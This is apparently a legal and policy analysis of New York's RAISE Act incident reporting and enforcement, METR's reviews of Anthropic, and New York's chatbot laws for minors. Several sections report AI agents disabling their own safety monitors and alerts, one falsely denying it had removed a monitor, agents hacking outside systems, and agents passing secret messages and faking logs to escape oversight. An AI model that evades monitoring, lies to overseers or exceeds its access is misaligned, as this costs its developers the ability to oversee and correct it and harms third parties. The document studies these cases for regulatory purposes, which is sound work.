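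The evaluation exception probably wouldn't apply here, because it covers only evaluations designed to make a model deceive its developer. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) says the unauthorized access to Australian government websites happened "during internal training and evaluation", but nothing published suggests that a research task about medical spending was that kind of evaluation.

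OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by August 12, after a retrospective review of billions of agent runs, and emailed the Australian agency on September 10. If the incident had been reportable, the 72-hour deadline would have fallen by August 15 at the latest, 26 days before that email. The deadline would not have forced a report in the nearly eight weeks between the breach and August 12 unless OpenAI had learned the key facts earlier. The Act also doesn't require a developer to tell the victim, so a report to the New York office might not have reached the Australian agency.

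### Would the disabled monitors have counted?

In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which its agents weakened the systems that watch for misbehavior. On October 3, an agent working on a repair took an earlier instruction not to send messages as a reason to switch off automatic alerts to the company's security team. In the second case, discovered on October 6, an agent moving a program removed the program's monitoring component to match an example it was copying, then falsely told the user that it had not. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reported that both agents had considered whether to preserve the safeguards and had interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them.

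Nobody was hurt, so only the deception category could apply. Both cases happened during internal coding jobs, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), so they seem to fall outside the exception for evaluations designed to elicit deception.

The October 3 case probably does not qualify because no deception was reported. The agent weakened monitoring by turning off the alerts, but no report describes it lying about the change or disguising it. The answer could be different if evidence showed that the agent had presented the change as harmless so that nobody would turn the alerts back on.

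The false denial is a much closer case. The agent misled the programmer it was working for, who was presumably acting for OpenAI, so the deception was against the developer. But under the Act, the model must have used deception "to subvert" controls or monitoring, and this agent had already removed the monitor when it made the denial. OpenAI could argue that the lie was a separate fault, and a regulator could answer that it helped to keep the monitor off. The outcome would depend on whether the agent's records show that it knew the denial was false, and whether the denial delayed anyone in restoring the monitor.

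The remaining question is whether there was a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI suggested that the behavior might be "benign" over-persistence, meaning that the agent was too eager to finish its task, but admitted that it had no satisfying explanation. The Korea Times also reported several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off. The agent that made the false denial ran on GPT-6 Astra. Astra's hacking ability would help decide the question, because hiding a missing monitor is more worrying in a model that can carry out serious cyberattacks. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) presented the company's earlier incidents, including the Hugging Face hack, as proof of how capable AI is at hacking.

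OpenAI is developing tests of whether its models have a general tendency to evade monitoring. A positive result would greatly strengthen the case for reporting. In the meantime, a developer could argue that it doesn't yet have the facts for a reasonable belief, so the reporting period has not begun. That argument gets weaker as similar cases accumulate. A cautious company would probably report the false denial within three days of finding it, but a company that didn't would have a respectable defense.

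### How much of 2026 the duty would have reached

California is the best guide because a law with an almost identical definition was already in force there when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reported that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. According to the site, California's law also didn't cover several other cases, including the hijacking of a German website and unauthorized access to outside companies' systems by Anthropic's and Meta's models.

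New York could reach a different conclusion from California's about Hugging Face. KQED explained California's result by saying that the law covers only incidents that injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that it expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That explanation omits the deception category and reads the exclusion broadly. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and such a test is not obviously "designed to elicit" deception of OpenAI itself.

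Outside investigators also found evidence of deception. Mission Local reported their finding that the agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. Their report came out in late August, after Snow had testified. If the agents faked the logs to hide from OpenAI's monitoring, the hack could well have been a critical safety incident, since about 700 agents had joined an unsupervised cyberattack on another company. The hack is probably the strongest case for a report among the incidents of 2026, though that depends on what the agents were trying to achieve and on an untested reading of the exclusion.

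A high threshold may be justified because an office that receives reports of every minor fault may miss a serious one. California's emergency services office told Mission Local that its law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is sensible, but a threshold could exclude minor faults and still cover an agent that breaks into a government's computers. Even OpenAI, which had opposed California's law, asked the state to strengthen it after the hack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Ziosi et al., 2026), likewise concluded that California would need to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

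An AI incident can lead to a lawsuit even if nobody was required to report it. In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that a lack of safeguards had led to the Hugging Face hack, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026). But the public knew about the hack because the two companies had disclosed it.

On the public evidence, New York's incident-reporting duty would have covered perhaps two of these episodes, the Hugging Face hack and the false denial about the monitor, and OpenAI could have contested both. The duty would not have covered the Medicare breach or most of the other break-ins. The quarterly summaries might have included some of the same problems if the companies had assessed them as catastrophic risks from internal use.

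DIGIT may be able to narrow the gap without a new law, because the Act lets it consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. It could try to require large developers to report whenever a model enters an outsider's computer system without permission. A developer might object that the legislature had already decided which incidents count, and a court would then have to rule on how far DIGIT's power goes.

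## How a violation would be found, proved and punished

The ASSET unit has no inspectors inside AI companies and no guaranteed access to the confidential reports those companies send to DIGIT, so a RAISE Act case will probably start with a published document or a tip. In the earlier example, a large developer's framework promises safeguard checks by two outside teams for any model above a certain threshold. If the developer released such a model in March 2027 after only one team had finished, it would break the law, but someone outside the company would have to find out before the attorney general could act.

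### Where the first sign could come from

The easiest evidence to get is what the company publishes. Its report on the new model must summarize the role of outside evaluators. If the summary mentions only one team, anyone who has read the framework can see the problem. A more careful company might write only that "external experts evaluated the safeguards", which would be true whether there was one team or two. The attorney general's lawyers could argue that this was misleading, but they would need a reason to suspect it.

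DIGIT might not help much here. Skipping a promised check is not a critical safety incident, so the company would not have to report it within 72 hours. Even when DIGIT receives something relevant, it only has to "consider" sharing it, and the text published by the New York State Senate lets DIGIT first weigh risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. A standing agreement to share every report would solve most of this, and nothing in the Act prevents one.

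Complaints from the public are more useful for consumer products, where a parent can see what a chatbot told a child, than for safety plans, because subscribers can't see how many teams tested a model. Other companies may know more. A company that suffered a break-in has its own logs, and a developer that waited for a second team to test its model has a reason to complain about a rival that didn't.

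Employees are best placed to see a violation. *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026) reported that the attorney general's September alert invited reports from any worker with relevant inside knowledge and named no company or investigation. Workers can report anonymously through the office's online portal. In the example, an employee could supply the email in which a manager decided not to wait for the second team.

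### What protects a worker who reports

The amended RAISE Act has no whistleblower clause, so a worker in New York would rely mainly on section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which applies to employers generally. It forbids an employer to fire, demote, threaten or otherwise punish a worker for telling a supervisor or a public body about conduct that the worker reasonably believes is illegal or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The worker is protected even if that belief turns out to be wrong. Former employees and individual contractors have the same protection.

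From January 1, section 740 should cover a report that a large developer has broken its own framework, because breaking it will be illegal. If a smaller developer ignored a voluntary safety plan, an employee who reported it would probably have to show a danger to the public to be covered.

Before going to a public body, the worker must normally make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and give the company a reasonable chance to fix the problem. This requirement makes it harder to stay anonymous when using the portal, because a tester who complains to her manager in March will be an obvious suspect when a subpoena arrives in June. The law waives the requirement in some situations, including when the worker reasonably believes that the company would destroy evidence, or that the supervisor already knows and won't act. The second exception would probably apply in the example if the tester's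 own manager had made the decision.

A worker who suffers retaliation has two years to sue. A court can order the company to reinstate the worker and make up the lost pay, and can add punitive damages if the company acted willfully or maliciously. But the worker has to bring the case and live without the salary in the meantime, and the RAISE Act does not give informants a share of any penalty.

Confidentiality agreements are a limited obstacle to reporting a violation, because federal trade-secret law gives immunity to anyone who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official, including a state official, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity would not cover giving the secret to a newspaper, and it may not cover a warning about something dangerous but legal.

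Many of the people with the best evidence work in California, where New York's section 740 may not protect them. California's frontier AI law protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, but the only government offices it lists for their reports are California's attorney general and federal authorities. California's general whistleblower law covers reports of illegal conduct to a government or law enforcement agency, which probably includes one in New York. Because this protection isn't certain, an engineer in San Francisco would be wise to ask a lawyer before using James's portal.

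### How the office would investigate

The unit can demand evidence before it sues anyone. Section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law, the attorney general's broadest tool against businesses, lets the office subpoena documents or sworn testimony when it investigates repeated or persistent fraud or illegality. A subpoena is legally binding, but the company can ask a judge to cancel or narrow it. The judge will generally want the office to show that it has authority over the subject, some factual basis for its inquiry, and a reason to think the material is relevant. An employee's account would often be enough, and a contradiction between two published documents might be too.

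Developers must keep the unredacted passages of the document for five years, so investigators have one definite thing to request. The rule doesn't cover emails, logs or test results that a developer never put in the document. But courts can penalize a company that destroys evidence after it has reason to expect a lawsuit.

Asking for the right records may be the hardest part, because a company may not know what it has. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into real outside systems during tests. The search found three incidents, which the company disclosed in July, but missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth, from January. Anthropic found that set in August while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The company then searched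 about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

An honest response to a July subpoena for "all known incidents" would therefore have listed only three. A demand for the underlying transcripts would have been more useful, if the unit had the people and software to search them. Anthropic found the fourth incident only because it was preparing records for outsiders, which suggests that an investigation can lead a company to find problems before the attorney general's office reads the records.

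If the evidence holds up, the company will often prefer to settle. New York law lets the attorney general accept an "assurance of discontinuance", a written promise to stop the conduct, which can include payments and reforms. If the company later breaks the promise, the breach counts as initial proof that it violated the law. If there is no settlement, the office files a case in the state's Supreme Court, a trial court despite its name. The office would probably have three years from the violation to seek RAISE Act penalties, and six years to sue under section 63(12).

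In the example, the state would have to show that the framework promised two checks, that the model was above the threshold, and that the company released it after only one check. The state could show the first from the framework's text and the third from the dates of the checks and the release, but the second could require expert witnesses. If the company had loosened its framework the day before the release, the judge would also have to decide which version applied.

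### What the RAISE Act punishes

Section 1427 of the Act lets the attorney general seek penalties when a large frontier developer fails in one of four ways. Each type of failure would probably be discovered differently.

| Punishable failure | Likely first sign | Main difficulty in court |
|---|---|---|
| Failing to publish or send a required document that complies with the Act | A missing or thin document | Whether vague wording complies |
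| Making a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or the framework | An employee, or outside tests that contradict the company | Whether the statement was honest and reasonable |
| Failing to report a critical safety incident as required | The victim, or a later admission | Whether the event qualified, and when the company knew enough |
| Failing to follow its own framework | An employee, or two documents that don't match | What the framework actually promised |

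The list leaves out some of the Act's duties. A large developer that destroyed its unredacted documents after a year would break the five-year retention rule, but none of the four failures clearly covers that. Nor does any of them clearly cover skipping the annual review of a framework, unless the framework itself promises one.

A bigger omission is that section 1427 sets no penalty for smaller frontier developers that break any of their duties. A start-up that concealed a fatal loss of control would break the same reporting rule that applies to OpenAI, but the attorney general could not fine the start-up under this section.

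Injured people can't fill these gaps either, because the Act gives them no right to sue. It preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone else caused the harm. Anthropic might argue this about its four break-ins, which all happened in tests built by the same outside partner and wrongly connected to the internet. The argument could matter a great deal in a suit for damages under another law, but it wouldn't excuse a late report.

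### What section 63(12) could add

Section 63(12) may let the attorney general seek court orders against violations, a power the legislature took out of the 2025 bill. It applies to any person who engages in repeated or persistent fraud or illegality in business, and lets a court forbid the conduct and order restitution and damages. New York's highest court has also allowed judges to make defendants give up profits from the wrongdoing. The section itself contains no civil penalties.

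Courts have read "illegality" to include breaches of other state and federal laws. That probably explains why James's office told AI workers in September that it could pursue violations of the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law. In principle, the office could use section 63(12) against break-ins that don't count as critical safety incidents. But the federal law generally requires intentional access, and a company whose agent broke into a system unprompted would say it didn't intend the access.

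The section defines fraud more broadly than an ordinary fraud claim does. The state generally doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that anyone relied on the deception. James used it in 2022 to sue Donald Trump and the Trump Organization over inflated property values. Judges may still limit the remedy. In August 2025 an appeals court threw out an award of about half a billion dollars in that case as excessive, but left restrictions on the business in place.

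A court might not use section 63(12) to enforce the RAISE Act. A developer could argue that the legislature removed court orders from the bill and listed specific penalties instead, so the attorney general shouldn't be able to obtain such orders through an older law. The attorney general could answer that the Act expressly does not "limit any rights or remedies under existing law", which includes section 63(12). The attorney general's argument looks stronger, because legislators included that sentence in the same text that omitted the orders.

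If the attorney general won that argument, a judge could order the company in the example to stop offering its model until the second team had finished. The judge could also order a developer to publish a missing report or correct a false statement. But the RAISE Act doesn't make it illegal to offer a dangerous model, so a judge couldn't keep one off the market for that reason alone.

Section 63(12) could also reach smaller developers, because it applies to "any person" and a smaller developer that breaks its duties under the Act is still acting illegally. The state would have to show that the conduct was repeated or persistent. "Repeated" includes conduct that affects more than one person, so a false safety claim on a public website should qualify, but one late incident report might not. Even if the state won, it might get only an order to obey the law in future, because a missing report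 rarely costs customers money that the company could repay.

### How much a violation would cost

A first violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, and each later one up to $3 million, depending on severity. A company that committed four violations would pay at most $10 million. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, Fortune reported in November, citing the company's securities filing. At that rate, $3 million is about 23 minutes of sales, and $10 million is about 78 minutes. For a company just over the Act's $500 million revenue threshold, $3 million is a little more than two days of sales.

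The total penalty depends on how a court counts violations, and the Act doesn't specify a method. If the company in the example released three models without the second check, it may have committed one continuing violation, with a maximum of $1 million, or three, with a maximum of $7 million. An executive who repeated the same false claim in ten interviews might have made one false statement or ten, and ten would bring the maximum to $28 million.

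If a framework were missing for a whole year, counting each day as a separate violation would produce a maximum penalty of more than $1 billion. A court would probably reject that count, because the legislature wrote a daily penalty into another part of the same Act but not into this one.

"Subsequent" is unclear too. It could mean any violation after the first, or only one that follows a court's finding that the company had already broken the law. On the second reading, four violations in a single lawsuit might each count as a first, so the company would owe at most $4 million.

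DIGIT's own penalty, $1,000 a day for registration failures, is smaller still. A year without registering would cost $365,000, or less than three minutes of Anthropic's sales. The attorney general might be able to seek up to $1 million for the same failure, because a disclosure statement is arguably a document that the company must "transmit", and under the Act DIGIT's penalties are in addition to any others. The clause on DIGIT's penalties is also loosely drafted, as it refers to a "large frontier model", a term the Act never defines.

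### Whether fines would matter most

Few large developers would change a release date to avoid a $3 million fine. A court order delaying a release could cost them far more. Anthropic's sales averaged about $185 million a day in the third quarter, so if a new model brought in a tenth of that, a one-day delay would cost more than the maximum penalty for four violations. This comparison depends on the untested argument about section 63(12), but a company deciding whether to settle would have to take the risk into account.

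Companies may also worry about the evidence a lawsuit would reveal. During discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant documents, the state could obtain internal messages about why managers skipped a test, and question those managers under oath. A judge can keep trade secrets sealed, but that protection doesn't cover emails that are merely embarrassing. Customers, investors and injured people could use whatever became public in their own lawsuits under other laws. Companies selling shares must also tell investors about significant legal proceedings. This adds to the pressure on Anthropic, which had filed papers with federal regulators to sell shares to the public by late October, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

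There is some evidence against relying on publicity, since bad news about safety has not obviously lost a leading developer much business. Anthropic announced in July that its models had broken into outside systems, and its revenue that quarter was still about twelve times what it had been a year earlier. That growth had other causes, though, and customers may forgive a company that admits a mistake more readily than one that a court finds has lied.

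A company that expects prosecutors to read its emails may put fewer doubts in writing, and the RAISE Act does not require engineers to record their worries.

### Can outsiders tell when a company breaks its framework?

METR's work at Anthropic is the best available test because METR's staff have seen far more than the public has. In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed the company's claim that its models, as of July, posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of goals their developer did not intend (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Their best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm and less because of the company's safeguards and training.

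The reviewers also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They had read the company's internal version, and examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. So a lawyer working only from the company's website would have formed too favorable a view of its monitoring.

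The reviewers judged the evidence about risk, not compliance with a framework, so their findings don't show that Anthropic broke a law. A safety case can be weak without breaching any promise. The review was also fairly light, relying solely on the internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, although Jurkovic and colleagues wrote that the company made no redactions and that none of their conclusions changed.

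A later, deeper METR project took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). One question was whether AI had sped up Anthropic's research enough to cross an early warning threshold the company had set for itself. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the catastrophic risk was low but that it was "plausible" the July models had crossed the threshold, a finding still too uncertain to meet the standard of proof in a civil case.

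The public would have found the question harder still. Anthropic's public report in August put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that a figure above two seemed plausible. Anthropic also thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, so the public statement was defensible, but it gave readers less reason to doubt that the figure was below two than the private version did. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. A court could read such material under seal.

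Outsiders can catch simpler mistakes. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report and found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". Promises about procedure are also easy to check with the right records, which would show, for example, whether two teams had finished before a release. A promise to act when a model becomes "capable of" something leaves much more room for argument. The unit's first cases under the Act will therefore probably concern missing documents, late reports and skipped steps.

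Investigators must also check which promises are legally binding. According to Mowshowitz, Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, objected that Anthropic had created a "frontier compliance framework" that was weaker than its better-known safety policy and had no binding provisions on using models inside the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the arrangement as necessary for flexibility. New York's Act requires a framework to cover internal use but doesn't say how firm the commitments must be. If a company designates a weaker document as its legal framework, breaking a promise made only in a stronger one may not be a violation, unless the company also misled the public about it.

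### Who could supply the expertise

春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, reported for a Japanese news site that in October Anthropic began giving six staff from the evaluator METR nearly the same access to internal systems as its own risk-assessment team, and that Anthropic has no veto over publication of their risk analysis. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, had argued in September that METR was too small and too close to the company, and that Anthropic could withdraw whatever authority it granted. The last objection is hard to answer, because a company can't cancel a subpoena the way it can end a voluntary arrangement.

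The state has that authority but may lack METR's technical knowledge. The ASSET unit would need at least a few people who can read an evaluation log and tell whether a "completed" safety check tested anything important. DIGIT will receive reports from every registered developer, so if four companies report a certain kind of incident and a fifth never does, DIGIT is the office most likely to notice. DIGIT may also benefit from being part of the Department of Financial Services, which has long experience of supervising banks, but the RAISE Act doesn't expressly let DIGIT station examiners inside AI companies.

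The New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research (NYCAIRR), a new state center, could do some of the testing. It will test frontier systems independently, conduct research and train AI safety experts, according to Spangler (2026), in *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says*. It started with $30 million donated by Bloomberg co-founder Tom Secunda and others. CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* adds that the center's researchers will examine whether people can manipulate AI systems and whether the systems can produce dangerous results.

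The center would be most useful in a case about a false statement. If a developer claimed that its model could not give expert help with a biological weapon, researchers could test the public version and testify about what they found. They couldn't learn from outside how many teams had checked the model before its release, and the Act gives them no right to examine unreleased models. The center's training program may help the unit as much as its tests do, if some of the people it trains are willing to join the unit on a state salary.

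## The chatbot laws the unit will enforce

Chatbot cases should be easier to start than RAISE Act cases, because a parent's screenshot may already provide the main evidence. The ASSET unit will enforce two New York chatbot laws. The first has been in force since November 5, 2025, and protects people of any age who use AI companions, chatbots that simulate a personal relationship with the user. The second, Senate Bill 9051B (Assembly Bill 10379C), is meant to protect children, but it is stricter and covers far more products. Hochul signed it on October 28, 2026.

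### The 2025 law on AI companions

According to the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory's *Nationwide Wave Ahead?*, the AI companion law (Article 47 of the General Business Law) covers chatbots that simulate a sustained human relationship by retaining information from earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. An app that plays a user's boyfriend and asks every evening how the day went clearly fits. The law exempts customer-service bots and tools designed and marketed mainly for research, technical help or efficiency, so the maker of a general assistant could argue that the assistant is exempt.

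Section 1701, in the New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025), requires the company to give its companion a protocol for making "reasonable efforts" to detect when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or talks of self-harm. When that happens, the companion must refer the user to a crisis service such as the 988 hotline. The section doesn't require the company to contact anyone itself. Because the standard is reasonable effort, the company would not necessarily be in breach if its companion missed an obscure hint.

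The company must also tell users that they are not communicating with a human. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) requires a notice at the start of an interaction, but no more than once a day, and another at least every three hours if the interaction continues. Someone who talked to a companion from 8 p.m. until 3 a.m. would get notices at 8, 11 and 2. The company would need to give only one notice to a user who opened the app ten times in a day for a few minutes each time.

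According to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*, the attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for a violation, and the money goes to suicide prevention. A company that ran a companion for a year without a crisis protocol could owe almost $5.5 million, more than the RAISE Act's maximum for a first violation. The firm also notes that the law requires no reporting. A company therefore doesn't have to tell the state how often its protocol refers someone to a hotline, and the ASSET unit would have to test the companion or demand records to find out whether the protocol works.

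There is little sign of enforcement so far. Hochul publicly reminded companies of the law when it took effect, the public radio station WSHU (2025) reported. In the spring of 2026, the Business Council of New York State opposed the new bill in a memo, *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, arguing that the state should let the 2025 law work first because the attorney general had not yet had a chance to use it. Press reports on the October signing don't mention a case under the 2025 law, though reporters could easily have missed an investigation or a quiet settlement.

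### When the 2026 law takes effect

Sources disagree on when the new law takes effect. The signed text, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), gives January 1, 2027, and most news reports repeated that date. Three weeks later, the attorney general's announcement of the ASSET unit gave June 2027, according to *New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats*.

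Hochul most likely signed the bill on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, as happened with the RAISE Act. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) found an approval memo listed on the Senate's page for the bill and warned that it might change the date. The governor's press release said only that the restrictions would apply "in the coming months". James's office will bring the cases, so June is the better guide to when they could start. But the date in the law remains January 1 until the legislature passes an amendment, which could change more than the date.

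### Which companies it binds

The 2026 law applies to any "operator", with no threshold for revenue or computing power. An operator is whoever provides a covered chatbot to a user in New York, along with that company's affiliates, subsidiaries and owners. A covered chatbot is any generative AI system that people use in ordinary spoken or written language and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". ChatGPT seems to fit that description as well as companion chatbots do. Bot Mutiny cautions that no court or regulation has yet confirmed that the law covers general assistants, but it would take a strained reading to exclude them.

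The law exempts a business's internal systems. It also exempts chatbots for customer service, research, technical help or efficiency, but only if they can't discuss anything beyond their stated purpose.

The Manhattan bank that rents a model from OpenAI has no duties under the RAISE Act, but it would be an operator here. The bank is exempt if its chatbot can discuss only accounts and cards, but probably not if a customer can get the chatbot to talk about a divorce. Brinsa (2026), in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, makes the same point about any brand that puts a licensed model behind its own chat window and assumes compliance is the supplier's responsibility.

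The law covers only users who are physically in New York, so a Brooklyn teenager on holiday in Florida would lose its protection while there.

### The twelve unsafe features

The law calls a design feature unsafe if, "at any point" in an interaction, it does one of twelve things. In the order of the law's own clauses, these are:

- (a) suggesting that the chatbot is human, is alive or feels human emotions;
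- (b) stating or implying that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or is an authority figure;
- (c) offering personal opinions or emotional appeals, even when the user asks for them;
- (d) flattery or sycophancy;
- (e) bringing up the user's emotions unprompted;
- (f) using health information or personal matters that the user disclosed more than twelve hours ago or in any earlier session;
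- (g) deceiving minors about the fact that it is a machine without feelings;
- (h) simulating companionship, or deceiving minors, in some other way that the attorney general has identified by regulation;
- (i) promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or the unlawful use or abuse of drugs or alcohol;
- (j) encouraging the user to keep the conversations secret, withdraw from people or avoid seeking help;
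- (k) putting user engagement ahead of the chatbot's own safety guardrails;
- (l) producing, describing or facilitating sexually explicit conduct or child sexual abuse material.

Few people would defend offering a child the features in the last four clauses. The first six are more surprising because they include much of what makes a chatbot pleasant to use. Clause (a) also covers fictional characters, so a history app that lets pupils interview Abraham Lincoln might break the law unless it qualified as a research tool and refused to discuss any other subject. Clause (b) could apply to a study program that calls itself the pupil's tutor.

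The 2025 law defines AI companions partly by their unprompted emotional questions and their memory of earlier conversations. The 2026 law lists those questions, and most of the memory that matters to a relationship, as unsafe features. A product that fits the 2025 definition will almost always have at least one unsafe feature, so its maker could not offer it to minors without major changes. Fox Rothschild, a law firm, described New York as the first state to prohibit such features outright.

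Clause (h) lets the attorney general add to the list without going back to the legislature, which could be useful if companies find new ways to keep children attached. James can add only features that simulate companionship or deceive minors, so she couldn't, for example, ban a chatbot from writing a child's essays. Her office can also make rules to carry out the rest of the law, and can begin writing them before the law takes effect. Those rules could define terms such as "flattery" and "session", which the text leaves open. Critics say such vagueness makes the law hard to follow.

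James's office also helped write the bill. The New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill* says the office and Common Sense Media, an advocacy group for children's online safety, worked closely with the sponsor. The office should therefore know what the drafters intended, though a judge will rely on the bill's text.

### Off until the user is confirmed to be an adult

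An operator may provide an unsafe feature only if it doesn't actually know that the user is a minor and has used a permitted method to determine that the user isn't one. If it hasn't checked, the features must stay off even for adults. The law therefore goes further than the prohibition described in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026), which applies when a chatbot interacts with a child under 18.

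The second condition matters because a ban based only on actual knowledge would reward companies for not asking users' ages. It also means that an investigator doesn't have to find a child to test a chatbot. A lawyer in the ASSET unit could open an account in Manhattan, skip the age check and see whether the chatbot says it missed her.

A company could comply without checking anyone's age by switching the features off for everybody. *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (Yanes, 2026) states that companies "must verify a user's age", but the law requires this only if they offer the features.

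The permitted methods will come from regulations under the state's 2024 law on addictive social media feeds, the SAFE for Kids Act, and from any additional rules the attorney general writes for chatbots. Until those rules are in effect, the 2026 law sets its own requirements:

- The method must reasonably guard against circumvention and keep as little information as is reasonable.
- A company can accept a user's word that they are a minor, but not that they are an adult.
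- The company must offer more than one method. At least one of them must either work without a government ID or keep the user anonymous to the company.

The law doesn't name any technology. Software that estimates age from a selfie might qualify, as might an outside service that checks a passport and tells the chatbot company only that the user is over 18. LaCasse reported in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that one method must not rely on a government ID, but the word "either" in the law's text means the passport service could satisfy the rule by keeping the user anonymous.

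The company may use the information it collects only to determine age, and must delete it immediately after the attempt unless another law requires keeping it. This protects users but makes it harder to show later that a check was sound. The company could presumably keep a note that a user passed, since the note is a result of the check, not information collected for it. A cautious company would also keep records of its method's accuracy in testing.

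The law seems to allow for errors in age checks. If a permitted check mistakes a 16-year-old for an adult, the company has not broken the law, because it used a proper method and doesn't know the user's age. A harder case is a teenager who passes the check and then mentions tenth-grade homework. A person reading the conversation would realize the mistake, but it isn't clear that a company has "actual knowledge" of something that only its software has processed.

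### A worked example: the assistant that remembers

Suppose a 15-year-old in Buffalo tells a general-purpose assistant that her chest hurts when she runs and that she is scared. The next day she opens a new conversation and asks for a training plan for a 5K. The assistant replies, "Welcome back! I've been worried about you. Are you still scared about those chest pains? I'm proud of you for telling me. Let's start with a gentle plan."

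The company has not checked her age. Almost every sentence after the greeting raises a problem, though most people would probably find the reply kind.

| What the assistant wrote | Clauses | Does the law forbid it? |
|---|---|---|
| "I've been worried about you" | (a) | Yes. It suggests that the chatbot feels a human emotion |
| "Are you still scared about those chest pains?" | (e), (f) | Yes. She asked only for a training plan, and the pains come from an earlier session |
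| "I'm proud of you for telling me" | (a), (d) | Probably. Pride is a human emotion, but whether praise like this is flattery is open to argument |
| "Let's start with a gentle plan" | (f) | Yes, if the plan is gentle because of what she said on Tuesday |

A colder tone would not be enough, as the last sentence shows, because clause (f) restricts the use of old information whether or not the chatbot mentions it. The company would have to keep Tuesday's disclosure from reaching the model when it writes Wednesday's answer. It could filter health and personal details out of the assistant's memory, but "matters personal to the user" is a broad phrase and a filter will miss things. Many companies would probably find it simpler to switch off memory between sessions for everyone they have not confirmed as an adult. They would also have to train or instruct the model not to claim feelings or ask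 about the user's feelings unprompted.

The company would not have to delete Tuesday's conversation because, as Brinsa notes, the clause covers the use of information and not its storage. Hochul, however, said at the signing that chatbots would no longer be allowed to "keep" sensitive information about a minor's health.

If the girl had returned to the same conversation nine hours later, the answer would depend on whether she was still in the same "session", a term the law doesn't define.

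The worry is that the assistant will now give a girl with chest pains a demanding running plan. The Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies data protection, gives a similar example, which Brinsa repeats. A child mentions a peanut allergy, asks the next day about a candy bar that contains peanuts, and gets no warning because the chatbot is not allowed to use what the child told it earlier.

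Good design could avoid much of this danger. An assistant could ask anyone who wants a training plan about pain or medical conditions, which are symptoms and not emotions. If the girl mentioned her chest again in reply, the assistant could tell her to see a doctor before running. It could also tell every customer that the candy bar contains peanuts. But these fixes work only for risks that a designer has thought of, and an assistant with a memory could catch others.

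Suicide risk is the most serious case. If a teenager told a chatbot on Monday that he wanted to die, and on Tuesday asked how many pills of some medicine are dangerous, Monday's conversation would be the best reason for alarm. Clause (f) contains no exception for emergencies. The maker of an AI companion could argue that its crisis protocol should still be able to use Monday's conversation, because the 2026 law expressly leaves the 2025 law in place. The maker of a general assistant that falls outside the 2025 law could not make that argument. The attorney general could issue a regulation saying that the office will not treat safety warnings as a forbidden use, but an exception passed by the legislature would be safer.

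### Penalties, and the destruction of algorithms

The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, along with damages, the company's profits from the violation and repayment of users' money. Unlike the RAISE Act, this law expressly allows court orders to stop a violation, including temporary orders while a case is under way. The office can also sue when a company is "about to" break the law.

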